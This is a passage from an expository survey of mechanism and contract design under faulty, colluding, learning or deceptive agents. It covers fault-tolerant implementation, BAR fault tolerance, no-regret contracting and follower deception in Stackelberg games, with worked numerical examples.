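Most agents would never commit sabotage, so a principal that prepares for it may waste money on honest agents. How serious this is depends on the protection. Paying an honest agent 7.78 instead of 1.25 costs the principal 5.875, but the agent receives that money and total welfare is still 8. The restricted job destroys value, since it cuts every honest agent's expected output from 9 to 7.2. An honest agent that posts a bond loses only the temporary use of its money, provided nobody accuses it falsely.

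High pay is usually the worst of the three options for the principal. Suppose some agents are spiteful, with s = 0.5, and the rest care only about their own payoff. Paying everyone 7.78 guarantees the principal 2, but paying 1.25 and accepting occasional sabotage is better unless more than 33% of agents are spiteful. The restricted job at 1.25 becomes the best option well before that, when 18% are spiteful.

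Few employers would expect 18% of their staff to be saboteurs, so on these numbers the objection is usually right. If sabotage could do much more damage, though, the restricted job can be worth its cost even when hostile agents are rarer. They may also be too rare for the principal to estimate their share accurately. A principal that has hired 100 agents at random and seen no sabotage can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% are hostile. At 3%, the restricted job is worth its cost if sabotage in the full job would cost the principal more than about 60, or six times the value of a success.

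## Can a mechanism work when some of its participants behave arbitrarily?

A bond protects the principal against sabotage only if both sides accept the evidence that sabotage took place. If several people know what happened, the principal can ask all of them and compare their answers. As long as only a few are careless or hostile, the others can outvote them, no matter how large their errors are or how much they are willing to lose to do harm.

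In implementation theory, a planner wants to choose an outcome that depends on something the participants know and the planner does not, usually their own preferences. A choice rule lists the acceptable outcomes for each possible set of preferences. The planner designs a game that specifies what each participant may announce and which outcome follows from each combination of announcements. The game implements the choice rule if, for every set of preferences, its equilibrium outcomes are exactly those the rule lists.

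### Five participants and a majority vote

Suppose five participants all know whether a contractor has finished a job, and the planner acts on whatever most of them report. One participant is faulty and lies, while the other four are rational and plan to tell the truth. If one of those four lies instead, three truthful reports remain, which is still a majority. A rational participant therefore cannot change the outcome by lying, whoever the faulty participant is and whatever it reports.

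With four participants, one fault and one rational lie would leave only two truthful reports, which is not a majority. In general, k faults and one rational lie leave n − k − 1 truthful reports out of n. This is more than half when

k < n/2 − 1

Five participants can therefore tolerate one fault, seven can tolerate two, and 101 can tolerate 49.

A majority vote makes a shared lie as stable as the truth. If five participants vote and all report that an unfinished job is finished, none of them can change the outcome, even with the help of a faulty participant. The planner needs rules that keep truthful reporting stable despite a few faults but make a shared lie unstable.

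### Fault tolerant equilibrium

Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, worked out when a mechanism can work even though some participants behave arbitrarily. In his model, the planner and the non-faulty participants know that at most k participants are faulty, but not which ones, exactly how many, or what they will do. Faulty participants may have misunderstood the rules, want to wreck the mechanism, or care about something it leaves out. For example, voters who prefer one of two candidates may stay at home to punish him.

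A k-fault tolerant Nash equilibrium gives each participant an action that is best for it whatever up to k of the others do, as long as the rest keep to their own equilibrium actions. Let M be any set of at most k participants other than i, and let R be everyone else apart from i. With stars marking equilibrium actions, the condition in terms of payoffs is

uᵢ(a*ᵢ, a*_R, a_M) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*_R, a_M)

for every participant i, every alternative action aᵢ, every such set M, and every combination of actions a_M that its members might take.

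If k = 0, M is empty and this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If k = n − 1, M can contain all the other participants, so each action must be best whatever anyone else does, which economists call weakly dominant. The condition becomes harder to meet as k rises. Participants don't need to guess who is faulty, because their equilibrium actions are best whoever it is.

Even a very robust equilibrium can produce the wrong outcome. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction is always best for a selfish bidder, so it is fault tolerant for every k up to n − 1. Yet a single faulty bidder who bids above everyone's true value will win the item. Eliaz therefore sets two requirements for fault tolerant implementation:

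1. The outcomes of the k-fault tolerant equilibria are exactly those that the choice rule allows.
2. The outcome remains one that the rule allows if up to k participants depart from such an equilibrium in any way.

### Which choice rules can tolerate faults?

Eliaz proves that a planner with at least three participants can meet both requirements if k is below n/2 − 1 and the choice rule satisfies two conditions. One is no veto power, which requires the rule to allow an outcome c if at least n − 1 participants think no outcome is better, so one participant cannot block it.

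The other condition is k-monotonicity. If the rule allows outcome c under one set of preferences but not under another, there must be an alternative b and a group of at least k + 1 participants who all like c at least as much as b under the first set. At least one of them must prefer b to c under the second. When k = 0, this is the condition Eric Maskin identified for ordinary Nash equilibrium. The group needs at least k + 1 members so that it always includes someone who is not faulty.

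Some rules that work without faults fail this test. One such rule allows any outcome that at least one of three participants ranks first. If one participant ranks a above b above c, and the other two rank b above a above c, the rule allows a and b. If the first participant then changes its mind and ranks b first, the rule no longer allows a. The change depends on that participant alone, because the other two always preferred b to a. A rule that always picks the same participant's favourite outcome fails for the same reason, since no one could correct that participant's mistakes.

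Eliaz's proof constructs a game that works for every choice rule meeting the conditions. Each participant announces everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number. With five participants and at most one fault, the rules are as follows:

1. If at least four participants agree on the preferences and on an outcome that the choice rule allows for them, that outcome takes place.
2. If exactly three agree, their outcome still takes place unless the other two agree on an alternative. Under the preferences that the three announced, neither of the two may like this alternative better.
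3. In all other cases, whoever announced the largest number picks the outcome.

Suppose everyone intends to tell the truth and one participant is faulty. A rational participant could join the faulty one to trigger the exception in the second rule, but it would not prefer the resulting outcome.

Suppose all five participants announce false preferences that lead to an unacceptable outcome. By k-monotonicity, there is an alternative that two participants like no better than this outcome according to the announced preferences, but that one of them actually prefers. If the other were faulty and asked for this alternative, the one who prefers it would gain by asking for it too. The shared false announcement is therefore not a fault tolerant equilibrium.

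The third rule prevents general disagreement from being stable, because a participant who dislikes the outcome can always name a larger number. Economists have criticised games of this kind as implausible. Eliaz also designed simpler games for particular problems, including trading in an exchange economy and awarding a single prize.

### Awarding a prize

Suppose a planner wants to give a flat to whichever of five people values it most. All five know who that is, but the planner doesn't. Each person would most like to receive the flat. Failing that, they would like it to go to the person who values it most, and they would rather the planner kept it than gave it to anyone else. Call the five A, B, C, D and E. A values the flat most, and at most one of the five is faulty.

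Each person names a recipient and lists a set of people. The list matters only under the third rule:

1. Anyone whom at least four people name receives the flat.
2. Anyone whom exactly three people name also receives it, unless the other two agree on someone outside their pair, who then receives it instead.
3. Otherwise the planner keeps the flat, unless exactly one person has named themselves, has one other supporter, and has correctly listed the pair.

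If everyone intends to name A and one person is faulty, A still gets at least four votes. Suppose B is faulty and names C. D could give C the flat by also naming C, but D would rather A had it. C cannot use B's vote to win the flat, because a pair cannot award it to one of its own members.

Now suppose all five name B. If C were faulty and named A, D would want to name A as well, because the flat would then go to A instead of B. So all five naming B is not a fault-tolerant equilibrium. Disagreement is not stable either, because under the third rule a faulty vote could give someone a reason to claim the flat by naming themselves and listing their new supporter.

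### Would participants abandon a shared lie?

In these games, a shared lie is unstable because participants might expect a particular fault. If all five are certain that the others are rational, naming B is still a Nash equilibrium. Eliaz acknowledges this, but argues that to sustain the lie, participants would have to know what the others expect the faulty ones to do, whereas telling the truth requires no such knowledge. This is a good reason to expect strangers to tell the truth, but it is less convincing for people who can agree on a story beforehand.

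The same problem makes the mechanism sensitive to k. A game designed for two faults may fail if participants expect at most one, because they then rule out some of the faults that would have made a lie unstable.

A slight preference for honesty removes the need for such elaborate games. In *Direct Implementation with Minimally Honest Individuals*, Ortner (2015) assumes that participants tell the truth whenever lying would gain them nothing. He proves that with at least five such participants and k = 1, truth-telling is the only fault tolerant equilibrium of a simple majority vote. The planner follows any report that more than half of the participants make, and otherwise chooses an outcome fixed in advance.

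If everyone tells the same lie, no single participant can change the outcome, so each would rather tell the truth and the lie breaks down. A lie told by three out of five participants survives if the liars benefit, because each liar's vote is decisive. But if one of the two honest participants might mistakenly join them, the lie would have four votes and no liar's vote would be decisive. Each liar would then prefer to tell the truth, so this lie is not fault tolerant either.

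Both models assume that every non-faulty participant knows all the relevant facts. *Fault Tolerant Bayesian Implementation in Exchange Economies* (Doghmi and Ziad, 2007) relaxes this assumption and obtains the same bound on k. It still requires that any k participants together know all the facts. When k = 1, every participant must know everything, so the result covers new cases only when k is at least 2, which requires at least seven participants.

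### When there is no trusted planner

Eliaz's planner collects the announcements and applies the rules correctly. In a distributed mechanism, the participants' own computers pass on the messages and do the calculations, so a faulty participant can also interfere with both steps. Computer scientists use the term "Byzantine", from a puzzle about an army with traitors among its generals, for a component that may do anything. They traditionally assumed that all the other components follow their programs, but the owner of a computer may change its program for selfish reasons.

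In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) model participants as Byzantine (behaving arbitrarily), rational (selfish) or altruistic (following the program even against their own interest). Their guarantees hold with up to (n − 2)/3 Byzantine participants out of n, even if all the others are selfish. They applied the model to a backup service whose users store copies of each other's files. Among 500 students in a dormitory, one of the groups they had in mind, this limit would allow 166 Byzantine users.

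A selfish user of the backup service would like others to store its files without storing theirs in return. The service therefore makes users sign their promises and replies. If a user promises to store a file and later sends back the wrong data, the two signed messages prove its misconduct. Silence is harder to punish because, as with a validator's missing vote, the accuser may be the one at fault. Users can refuse to serve anyone who doesn't send them an expected message and impose extra work on those who reply late.

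The prototype backed up 100 megabytes of data to ten computers in under four minutes, and users could recover the data even if three computers failed. Aiyer and colleagues use proofs to address the separate question of whether selfish users would cooperate. They assume that the service's benefit to users far outweighs the burden of taking part, that users prepare for the worst the Byzantine users could do, and that users follow the program when they would gain nothing by deviating. They count users who collude as Byzantine. A trusted authority must also control who joins, since otherwise one attacker could open enough accounts to exceed the limit on Byzantine users.

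### Coalitions

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, treat collusion separately from faults. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k participants can make any of its members better off by deviating together. It is t-immune if no group of up to t faulty participants can make anyone outside the group worse off. A (k, t)-robust equilibrium combines the two, so that no member of a coalition of up to k participants gains from deviating even if up to t others behave arbitrarily. Eliaz's equilibrium condition corresponds to k = 1.

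The t participants who behave arbitrarily may be generous rather than hostile. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, almost 70% of users shared no files, which is what selfish users would do, but the top 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

Abraham and colleagues show how selfish participants can share a secret. Suppose each of n people holds one piece, and they need all n pieces to read the secret. Everyone wants to learn it, but would prefer to be the only one who knows it. If they all agree to send their pieces at the same time, a person who sends nothing will read the secret while the others cannot.

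The solution uses many rounds. In each round, a trusted mediator gives everyone a new piece to send to the others. The pieces reveal the secret with probability α and are otherwise decoys, and nobody can tell which until they put the pieces together. If anyone withholds a piece, the others stop for good. Let U be a person's payoff when everyone learns the secret and m the most they could get by withholding a genuine piece, and let the payoff be 0 if nobody learns it. Withholding then yields at most αm, so sending the piece is at least as good if

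α ≤ U/m

If being the only one to know the secret is worth three times as much as knowing it along with everyone else, at most one round in three can be genuine, so the group needs at least three rounds on average.

If there are enough participants, they can replace the mediator with messages among themselves. The number needed depends on whether they can use cryptography and whether they have a punishment, such as stopping for good, that leaves deviators worse off. The table applies to games in which everyone moves once, at the same time.

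| Means available | Condition | Participants needed for a coalition of 2 and 1 fault |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | n > 3(k + t) | 10 |
| Private messages and a punishment | n > 2k + 3t | 8 |
| Cryptography | n > 2(k + t) | 7 |
| Cryptography and a punishment | n > k + 2t | 5 |

The designer doesn't need to know the participants' payoffs under the first condition, but does under the others. With cryptography, a coalition may still gain a very small amount by deviating. Abraham and colleagues conjectured that smaller groups cannot achieve the same guarantees.

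### When everyone's reply matters

The mechanisms above tolerate faults because no single participant can decide the outcome. Other mechanisms give every participant that power, which makes them vulnerable to much milder faults.

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) illustrates this with corporate takeovers. Suppose a raider could raise the value of a company's shares from 10 to 15. Shareholders who expect the takeover to succeed without them will not sell for less than 15. The raider then gains nothing from the improvement and cannot recover the cost of the bid. It can avoid this by offering 10 a share on condition that every shareholder sells. Anyone who refuses stops the takeover and keeps shares worth 10, so they gain nothing by refusing. The raider can then keep the whole increase in value.

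Now suppose each of N shareholders fails to reply with a small probability ε, perhaps because a letter gets lost. The probability that all of them reply is

(1 − ε)^N < e^(−Nε)

With 1,000 shareholders and ε = 1%, this probability is about 0.00004, so the bid will almost certainly fail. The raider could ask for only 990 acceptances, but each shareholder's reply would then matter only if exactly 989 others accepted. The chance of that is about 13%, or about 1.3% with 100,000 shareholders and a similar threshold. Most shareholders would therefore do better to hold out for 15.

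Segal proves that more elaborate offers don't solve the problem. If the number of agents, N, grows and the probability that each fails to reply, ε, shrinks, but Nε still grows without limit, the principal eventually does no better than if agents ignored their own effect on the outcome. In the takeover example, the raider stops bidding even if the takeover would create value. This happens even though none of the agents is hostile or irrational and the principal knows ε.

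### Agents who try and fail

Agents may also fail at a task despite doing their best. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) studies a principal that wants to assign a task when only the agents know their own costs and chances of success. If the principal picked the agent that claimed to be most reliable and paid it a fixed sum for success, agents with low costs would all claim to be certain of succeeding.

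In this mechanism, each agent reports its cost and its probability of success, and the principal assigns the task to the agent whose report implies the highest welfare. If that agent succeeds, it receives the full value of the task, which is 210 in the paper's example, minus the welfare that the next-best agent would have created. If it fails, it pays the principal an amount equal to the next-best agent's welfare.

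| Agent | Cost | Probability of success | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.9 | 129 |

Agent 3 gets the task. It receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 60 = 19. If agent 1 had claimed to be certain of success, it would have won the task, receiving 81 if it succeeded and paying 129 if it failed. Its expected payoff would have been −54, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

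The principal ends up with 110 whether agent 3 succeeds or fails. The agent bears all the risk, as it would if it bought the project from the principal, so it also has no reason to fail on purpose. But it must be able to pay the fine, which limited liability rules out. It must also be willing to take the risk, since it has a one-in-ten chance of losing 170, including its own cost. *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* (2015) shows that this type of mechanism gives agents a reason to be truthful only if they are risk neutral about such failures.

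If the principal values two tasks only when both succeed, and only one agent can do each task, either agent can demand almost the whole value. Porter and colleagues prove that no mechanism can then always choose the best assignment, make truth-telling the best strategy, and ensure that neither the agents nor the principal expect a loss, all at once. They leave irrational agents to future work because such agents can also change how the rational ones behave.

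### Too many faults or too few participants

Fault tolerance can fail completely once the number of faults exceeds the limit. In the prize example, two faulty people who both name C can take the flat from A, even if the other three vote as planned.

If faults are independent, a larger group is less likely to have more faulty participants than it can tolerate. If each participant has a 10% chance of being faulty, a group of five that can tolerate one fault exceeds that limit about 8% of the time. A group of 21 that can tolerate nine exceeds its limit about once in 80,000 cases. But a larger group doesn't help if the participants all misread the same instruction, or if the rules provoke the same reaction in most of them. The designer therefore needs evidence before assuming that k is small, especially since most buyers in the Melbourne experiment lied.

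If a mechanism has only two participants and their reports disagree, at least one report is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one. A mechanism for a buyer and a seller therefore has to rely on something else, such as fines. A principal with one agent has no second report to compare. Hiring four more agents for separate projects would not help, because none of them would know what the first agent did.

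## What changes when the principal and agent deal with each other repeatedly?

Even with only one agent, a principal can use repeated dealings to compare the agent's behaviour between rounds, estimate what the agent wants and adjust the contract. The agent can learn too, and it can act with future contracts in mind.

Repeated dealings make odd behaviour harder to interpret. An agent that shirks when working would pay more may have made a mistake or hold a false belief about the task. It may also be maximising its total payoff over many rounds when the principal has modelled only one round. Extra pay helps reduce mistakes, but an agent that looks ahead may be shirking to get the extra pay.

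### Limiting the average mistake

Researchers often describe a learning agent by its regret, which compares what it earned with what a simple alternative would have earned in hindsight. For external regret, the alternative is to take the same action in every round. If action a would have earned the agent uₛ(a) in round s, and the agent chose aₛ, its average external regret over T rounds is

max over a of (1/T) Σₛ [uₛ(a) − uₛ(aₛ)]

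An agent is no-regret if its average regret shrinks to zero or below as T grows. It can still make large mistakes, as long as they become rare enough.

Suppose the principal in the running example offers the same contract every round. At the standard payment of 1.25, a no-regret agent can shirk every time, because working would earn it no more. At a higher payment t, each round of shirking costs the agent an expected 0.8t − 1, so an agent with average regret r can shirk in at most a fraction r/(0.8t − 1) of rounds. If r is 0.01, the principal's best payment is about 1.56. The agent then shirks in at most 4% of rounds, and the principal averages at least 7.32. As r shrinks, this guarantee approaches 7.875.

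### Contracts without shared beliefs

*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) uses a stronger version of this condition to drop the assumption that the principal and agent agree on the odds. In its model, a state of the world determines what each action would produce in a given round. The states can come in any order, and both parties learn each round's state afterwards. In one example, a trivial task succeeds even if the agent shirks, an impossible task fails even if the agent works, and a moderate task succeeds only if the agent works. The running example fits this model if 10% of tasks are trivial, 10% are impossible and 80% are moderate.

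The principal uses past rounds to forecast the probability of each state. Its forecasts must be calibrated, so that when it forecasts an 80% chance of a moderate task, the task is moderate about 80% of the time. It then offers the contract that would be robust to errors of up to ε if the forecast were correct. In the running example, this contract pays (1 + ε)/0.8 = 1.25(1 + ε) on success, the same as a δ-robust contract with δ = ε.

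The principal aims to do nearly as well as the best fixed contract in hindsight, allowing for how the agent would have behaved under that contract. Camara and colleagues show that assuming the agent satisfies ordinary no-regret is too weak to ensure this, because an agent with private information can satisfy it without doing as well as it could.

Suppose the payment is 2.5 and the agent can tell in advance which tasks are moderate. It would earn 1.25 a round by always working and 1.45 by working only on moderate tasks, so it can waste 0.2 a round and still have no regret. That is enough to shirk on one moderate task in six, which lowers the principal's payoff by 1 a round. If the agent does this under the contract offered but would not have under some alternative, the principal may keep earning less than it would have under that alternative, however long the relationship lasts.

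Camara and colleagues therefore require the agent to have low counterfactual internal regret. Internal regret, also called swap regret, groups the rounds in which the agent took the same action and measures how much it could have gained by switching to another action in those rounds. The counterfactual version also groups rounds by what the agent would have done under each alternative contract. If the agent would have worked on some tasks and shirked on others, it can evidently tell them apart, and it must use that knowledge under its actual contract. The agent in the example would have to work on nearly all the moderate tasks.

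If the agent meets this condition and knows no more than the principal, the principal's average shortfall from the best fixed contract vanishes as the number of rounds grows, subject to some restrictions on the game. If the agent knows more, a shortfall can remain, but it is no larger than the cost of guarding against private information in a single round. In the first case, the bound on the shortfall is of order

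ε + (1/ε) × (agent's regret + forecasting error)

A larger ε costs the principal more in every round but makes the agent's mistakes less frequent.

These forecasts become impractical when there are many possible states, because the rounds and computing time they need grow exponentially. In *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, Collina, Roth and Shao (2023) reduce this to polynomial growth by requiring accurate forecasts only in situations that affect the choice of contract or the expected response. For linear contracts, they also drop a strong assumption that near-ties between the agent's actions do the principal little harm. Instead, the principal chooses contracts under which every alternative action is either clearly worse for the agent or almost as good for the principal.

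Collina and colleagues also explain why the principal has to assume something about the agent's motives. An agent could ignore its own payoff and do harm under whatever mechanism the principal uses, even though it would have cooperated under another. A no-regret guarantee therefore covers an agent that makes mistakes, but not one that will accept any loss to its own payoff in order to do harm.

### Exploiting an agent that learns from averages

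A principal that knows how its agent learns can sometimes earn more than it would from an agent that makes no mistakes. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that track the total each action would have earned so far and rarely choose an action whose total is well below the best. Several common learning algorithms work this way, and researchers call them mean-based.

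In their main example, success is worth 1 to the principal, and the agent has three levels of effort.

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

The best fixed contract earns the principal 1/3 a round, either by paying 1/3 on success for medium effort or 2/3 for high effort. Suppose the principal instead pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the T rounds and nothing after that. In the first half, the agent chooses high effort and the principal earns about 1/3 a round.

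By the halfway point, high and medium effort would each have earned the agent a total of about T/12. Once the pay stops, the total for high effort falls by 1/2 a round and the total for medium effort falls by 1/6, so the total for medium effort stays above zero until the last round. The agent therefore puts in medium effort without pay, and the principal earns 1/2 a round. Over all T rounds, the principal averages 5/12 a round, 25% more than under the best fixed contract.

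The agent ends up with a payoff of about zero. It has no external regret, because no single action repeated throughout would have earned it more. But it has swap regret, because it could have saved 1/6 a round in the second half by making no effort. Guruganesh and colleagues point out that if the agent has no swap regret, the principal can do no better than repeat the best fixed contract.

A free-fall contract is a constant contract followed by no pay. When the only outcomes are success and failure, some free-fall contract is provably optimal against mean-based agents. In the running example, it gains the principal nothing. The agent there works only while the average payment offered so far is at least 1.25, so paying early does not reduce the total. In the three-action example, the principal gains because the agent chooses medium effort in the second half based on what it would have earned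 in the first. In some problems, a free-fall contract leaves both parties better off than the best fixed contract does.

The principal also needs to know when the relationship will end. If the principal plans for T rounds and the relationship lasts 10T, it can keep the agent at medium effort by paying just over 1/3 from round T onwards. But its gain over the best fixed contract shrinks from 25% to 2.5%. If it plans for 10T rounds and the relationship ends after T, it gains nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the gain the principal can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end dates widens.

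A principal can exploit agents in this way when they rely on past experience after the contract has changed. An employee who read the new terms would stop work at once. Camara and colleagues rule out this reliance on past experience by measuring the agent's regret separately for each contract. Mean-based learning is a more plausible assumption for an employee who never sees the terms and has to work out what a new boss rewards.

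### Several learning agents

If several agents learn at once and none has external regret in the long run, their average pattern of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. For agents who each receive a share αᵢ of a joint reward f, this is a probability distribution over everyone's actions S such that, for every agent i and every fixed alternative Bᵢ,

E[αᵢ f(S) − c(Sᵢ)] ≥ E[αᵢ f(S with Sᵢ replaced by Bᵢ) − c(Bᵢ)]

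Here c is the cost of an agent's actions and E is the average over the distribution. The condition is the same as no external regret, except that it averages over the distribution instead of over rounds.

If the reward is submodular, the principal can modify a contract to keep a constant fraction of its payoff in every coarse correlated equilibrium. The main step in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* is to multiply every agent's share of the reward by a factor γ greater than 1 and add a tiny amount. In every such equilibrium of the new contract, the expected reward is then at least ½(1 − 1/γ) times the original expected reward.

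For example, suppose the agents' shares originally add up to 1/4, so the principal keeps 3/4 of the reward. If the principal doubles their shares, it keeps about half of a reward that may be only a quarter as large. This guarantees it about 1/8 of the original reward, or a sixth of what it had before. The original contract has no such guarantee. For a class of rewards somewhat broader than submodular ones, the principal sometimes cannot guarantee any constant share, even if the agents always reach a Nash equilibrium.

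### Agents with a wrong model of the task

Some agents maximise correctly but misjudge what their actions will produce. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, study a principal that knows the true odds and an agent that acts on different ones. To induce action i at the lowest cost, the principal solves a linear program with both sets of odds. Let qᵢⱼ be the true probability of outcome j after action i, and let bᵢⱼ be the probability the agent believes. The program is

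minimise Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ

subject to Σⱼ bᵢⱼ tⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ bₖⱼ tⱼ − cₖ for every other action k, and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome j

The agent acts on its own beliefs about the odds, but the principal's expected payment depends on the true odds. If the task has several steps, the principal works backwards from the last one, adding to each outcome the future payoff that the agent expects from it.

In the running example, a pessimistic agent needs more pay than a well-informed one, and an overconfident agent needs less.

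| Agent's belief about success if it works / shirks | Payment needed | Payoff the agent expects | Payoff the agent gets | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 (correct) | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 7.875 |
| 0.6 / 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 1 / 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 8.1 |

The overconfident agent accepts a contract that loses it money on average, and the principal gets more than the total welfare of 8.

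Yılmaz and colleagues compared agents with correct and incorrect models in 20 simulated trials with random rewards and costs. Each problem had five states, three actions and three steps. When the agent's model was wrong, the principal promised larger payments but paid out less and earned more than when the model was correct. This is likely because the cheapest contract pays for outcomes that the agent thinks are more common than they are.

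In further simulations, the principal didn't know the agent's model and had to identify it from about 300 candidates over 200 episodes. In each episode, the principal drew a candidate at random, weighted by its current beliefs, offered the best contract for that candidate, and updated its beliefs after watching the agent act. Only the agent's actions helped identify its model, because the outcomes followed the true odds whatever the agent believed.

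With three steps per episode, the principal's beliefs converged on the correct model. With only one step, the principal sometimes saw too few situations to tell the candidate models apart. When the correct model was not among the candidates, the principal's beliefs were no longer guaranteed to converge, although the principal lost less if some candidates were close to the correct model. Even a small error about the agent's beliefs could cause the principal a large loss.

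In these simulations, the principal could see the agent's actions, so there was no hidden-action problem. The agent did not choose its actions to influence what the principal would conclude, and it never revised its model. A real agent that lost 0.1 a round might eventually notice, and the principal's extra profit would then disappear.

### Agents who pretend to be another type

An agent with accurate beliefs may do that. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* illustrates this with a defender who can patrol one of two wildlife areas while a poacher attacks one of them. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, and only the poacher knows which. Each cell gives the payoffs of the defender, a type A poacher and a type B poacher, in that order.

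| | Poacher attacks area 1 | Poacher attacks area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender patrols area 1 | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1/3, 1 |
| Defender patrols area 2 | −1, 3, 1 | 0.99, −1, −1 |

Against a poacher known to be type A, the defender should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher. Under the usual tie-breaking assumption, the poacher attacks area 1 and the defender gets 0.5. Against a poacher known to be type B, the defender should patrol each area half the time, and it gets 0.

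The defender could find out which type it faces by patrolling area 1 for 60% of the time in one trial round. Type A would earn 0.6 by attacking area 1 and −0.2 by attacking area 2, while type B would earn −0.2 and 0.2 respectively. If both types maximise their payoff in that round, type A will attack area 1 and type B will attack area 2.

But a type A poacher who attacks area 2 in the trial gives up 0.8 once, and the defender then treats it as type B. From then on, the poacher gets 1 a round instead of 0, so it more than recovers the loss after one round. The defender gets 0 instead of 0.5. If the defender learned the poacher's true payoffs but looked only at the trial round, it would conclude that the poacher had made a large mistake.

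The defender can make this deception unprofitable by patrolling area 1 just over half the time against anyone who acts like type B. A true type B then attacks area 2, which lowers the defender's payoff by only about 0.005. A type A poacher pretending to be type B would also have to attack area 2, and would get −1/3 instead of 0. Type A therefore does better by behaving honestly, and the defender averages about 0.2475 instead of 0. This remedy assumes that an impostor has to keep acting like type B, since attacking area 1 would reveal its type.

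In larger games, finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard, even approximately. The problem becomes tractable if the leader can randomise over the strategies it uses against each type and requires honest behaviour to be optimal for every type. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) treats the follower's choice of deception as an optimisation problem.

A follower's deception can also help the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to enjoy mutual cooperation can persuade the leader to commit to cooperating. If the follower then cooperates too, in keeping with the pretence, each loses 1 instead of the 2 they would lose if both defected.

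### The ratchet effect

A closely related problem in contract theory is the ratchet effect, in which agents hold back because good performance would lead the principal to offer them tougher terms. The agent in the first section that shirked to get a higher payment is an example. Camara and colleagues mention a similar case in repeated sales, where a buyer may refuse a reasonable price, hoping for a lower one later.

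The ratchet effect can prevent the principal from profiting from a trial. Suppose an agent's cost is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The principal offers 1.25 in one trial round, then keeps that offer after a success or switches permanently to 2.5 after a failure. If agents consider only the current round, the principal earns 4.375 on average in the trial, 2.375 less than it would have earned by offering 2.5. It then gains about 0.21 a round from what it has learned, so it needs 12 later rounds to make up this loss.

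If agents look ahead, they may shirk in the trial to gain in later rounds. An agent with a cost of 1 raises the probability of failure by 0.8 when it shirks, and failure is worth 1.125 to it in every later round. Over 12 later rounds, its expected gain from shirking is 10.8. To make it work in the trial, the principal would have to pay 14.75, which is more than the success is worth. The principal does better by committing to pay 2.5 from the start.

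Camara and colleagues avoid the ratchet effect by having the principal base its contracts on past states and never on the agent's past actions. The agent can't get better future contracts by pretending, so the principal has better grounds for expecting low regret. But the principal must learn the state after every round, and in many contract problems it sees that a project succeeded without learning whether it would have succeeded without the agent's effort.

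A principal can also learn slowly, so that the benefits of deception come too late to be worthwhile for the agent. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) applies this idea to agents who value future payoffs less than present ones. Such an agent may still depart slightly from its best response, so the principal uses a learning method that tolerates small departures.

In the poaching example, suppose each round is worth 90% as much to the poacher as the one before. If the defender waits 24 rounds before acting on the trial, a type A poacher no longer gains by giving up 0.8 to mislead the defender. If each round is worth 99% as much, the defender has to wait about 480 rounds. Collina and colleagues note that the bounds on the principal's losses from this approach grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

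### What noisy responses reveal

Random errors can make an agent's payoffs easier to infer. An exact best response shows only which action the agent prefers, while the frequency of errors also shows how strongly it prefers that action. If an agent follows the quantal response model with a known precision λ, and pᵢ and pₖ are the probabilities that it chooses actions i and k, then

Uᵢ − Uₖ = (1/λ) ln(pᵢ/pₖ)

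*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) shows how a leader can recover a follower's payoffs from the follower's responses to its commitments. If the leader has m actions and can see the exact probabilities of the follower's responses, m well-chosen commitments are enough, however many actions the follower has. If the leader sees only one response at a time, the number of observations it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of leader actions times the number of follower actions. Methods that learn from exact best responses can need exponentially many observations in the worst case.

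Errors can also reveal risks that exact behaviour would hide. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower gets 1 from its better response and 0.9 from the other, whatever the leader does. An exact follower never chooses the worse response, so the leader cannot learn how close the two payoffs are. The leader's first action yields 1.1 if the follower chooses the better response and −99 if it errs. The second yields 0.9 if the follower chooses the better response and 100 if it errs. With λ = 7.6, an estimate from earlier experiments, the follower errs about 32% of the time, so the leader averages about −31 with the first action and 33 with the second.

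The advantage of noise depends on the size of the problem, and the running example is too simple for the principal to benefit. At a payment of 3, an agent with λ = 1 works about 80% of the time. The principal can estimate this from the success rate and infer a cost of about 1, but even after 400 rounds its estimate of the cost could easily be off by 0.3. With an exact agent, it could find the cost much faster by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. By trying ten payments seven times each, it could usually locate a cost between 0 and 8 to within 0.01.

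The principal must also know λ. If it assumes λ is 1 when the true value is 2, it overestimates the difference between the agent's payoffs by a factor of two.

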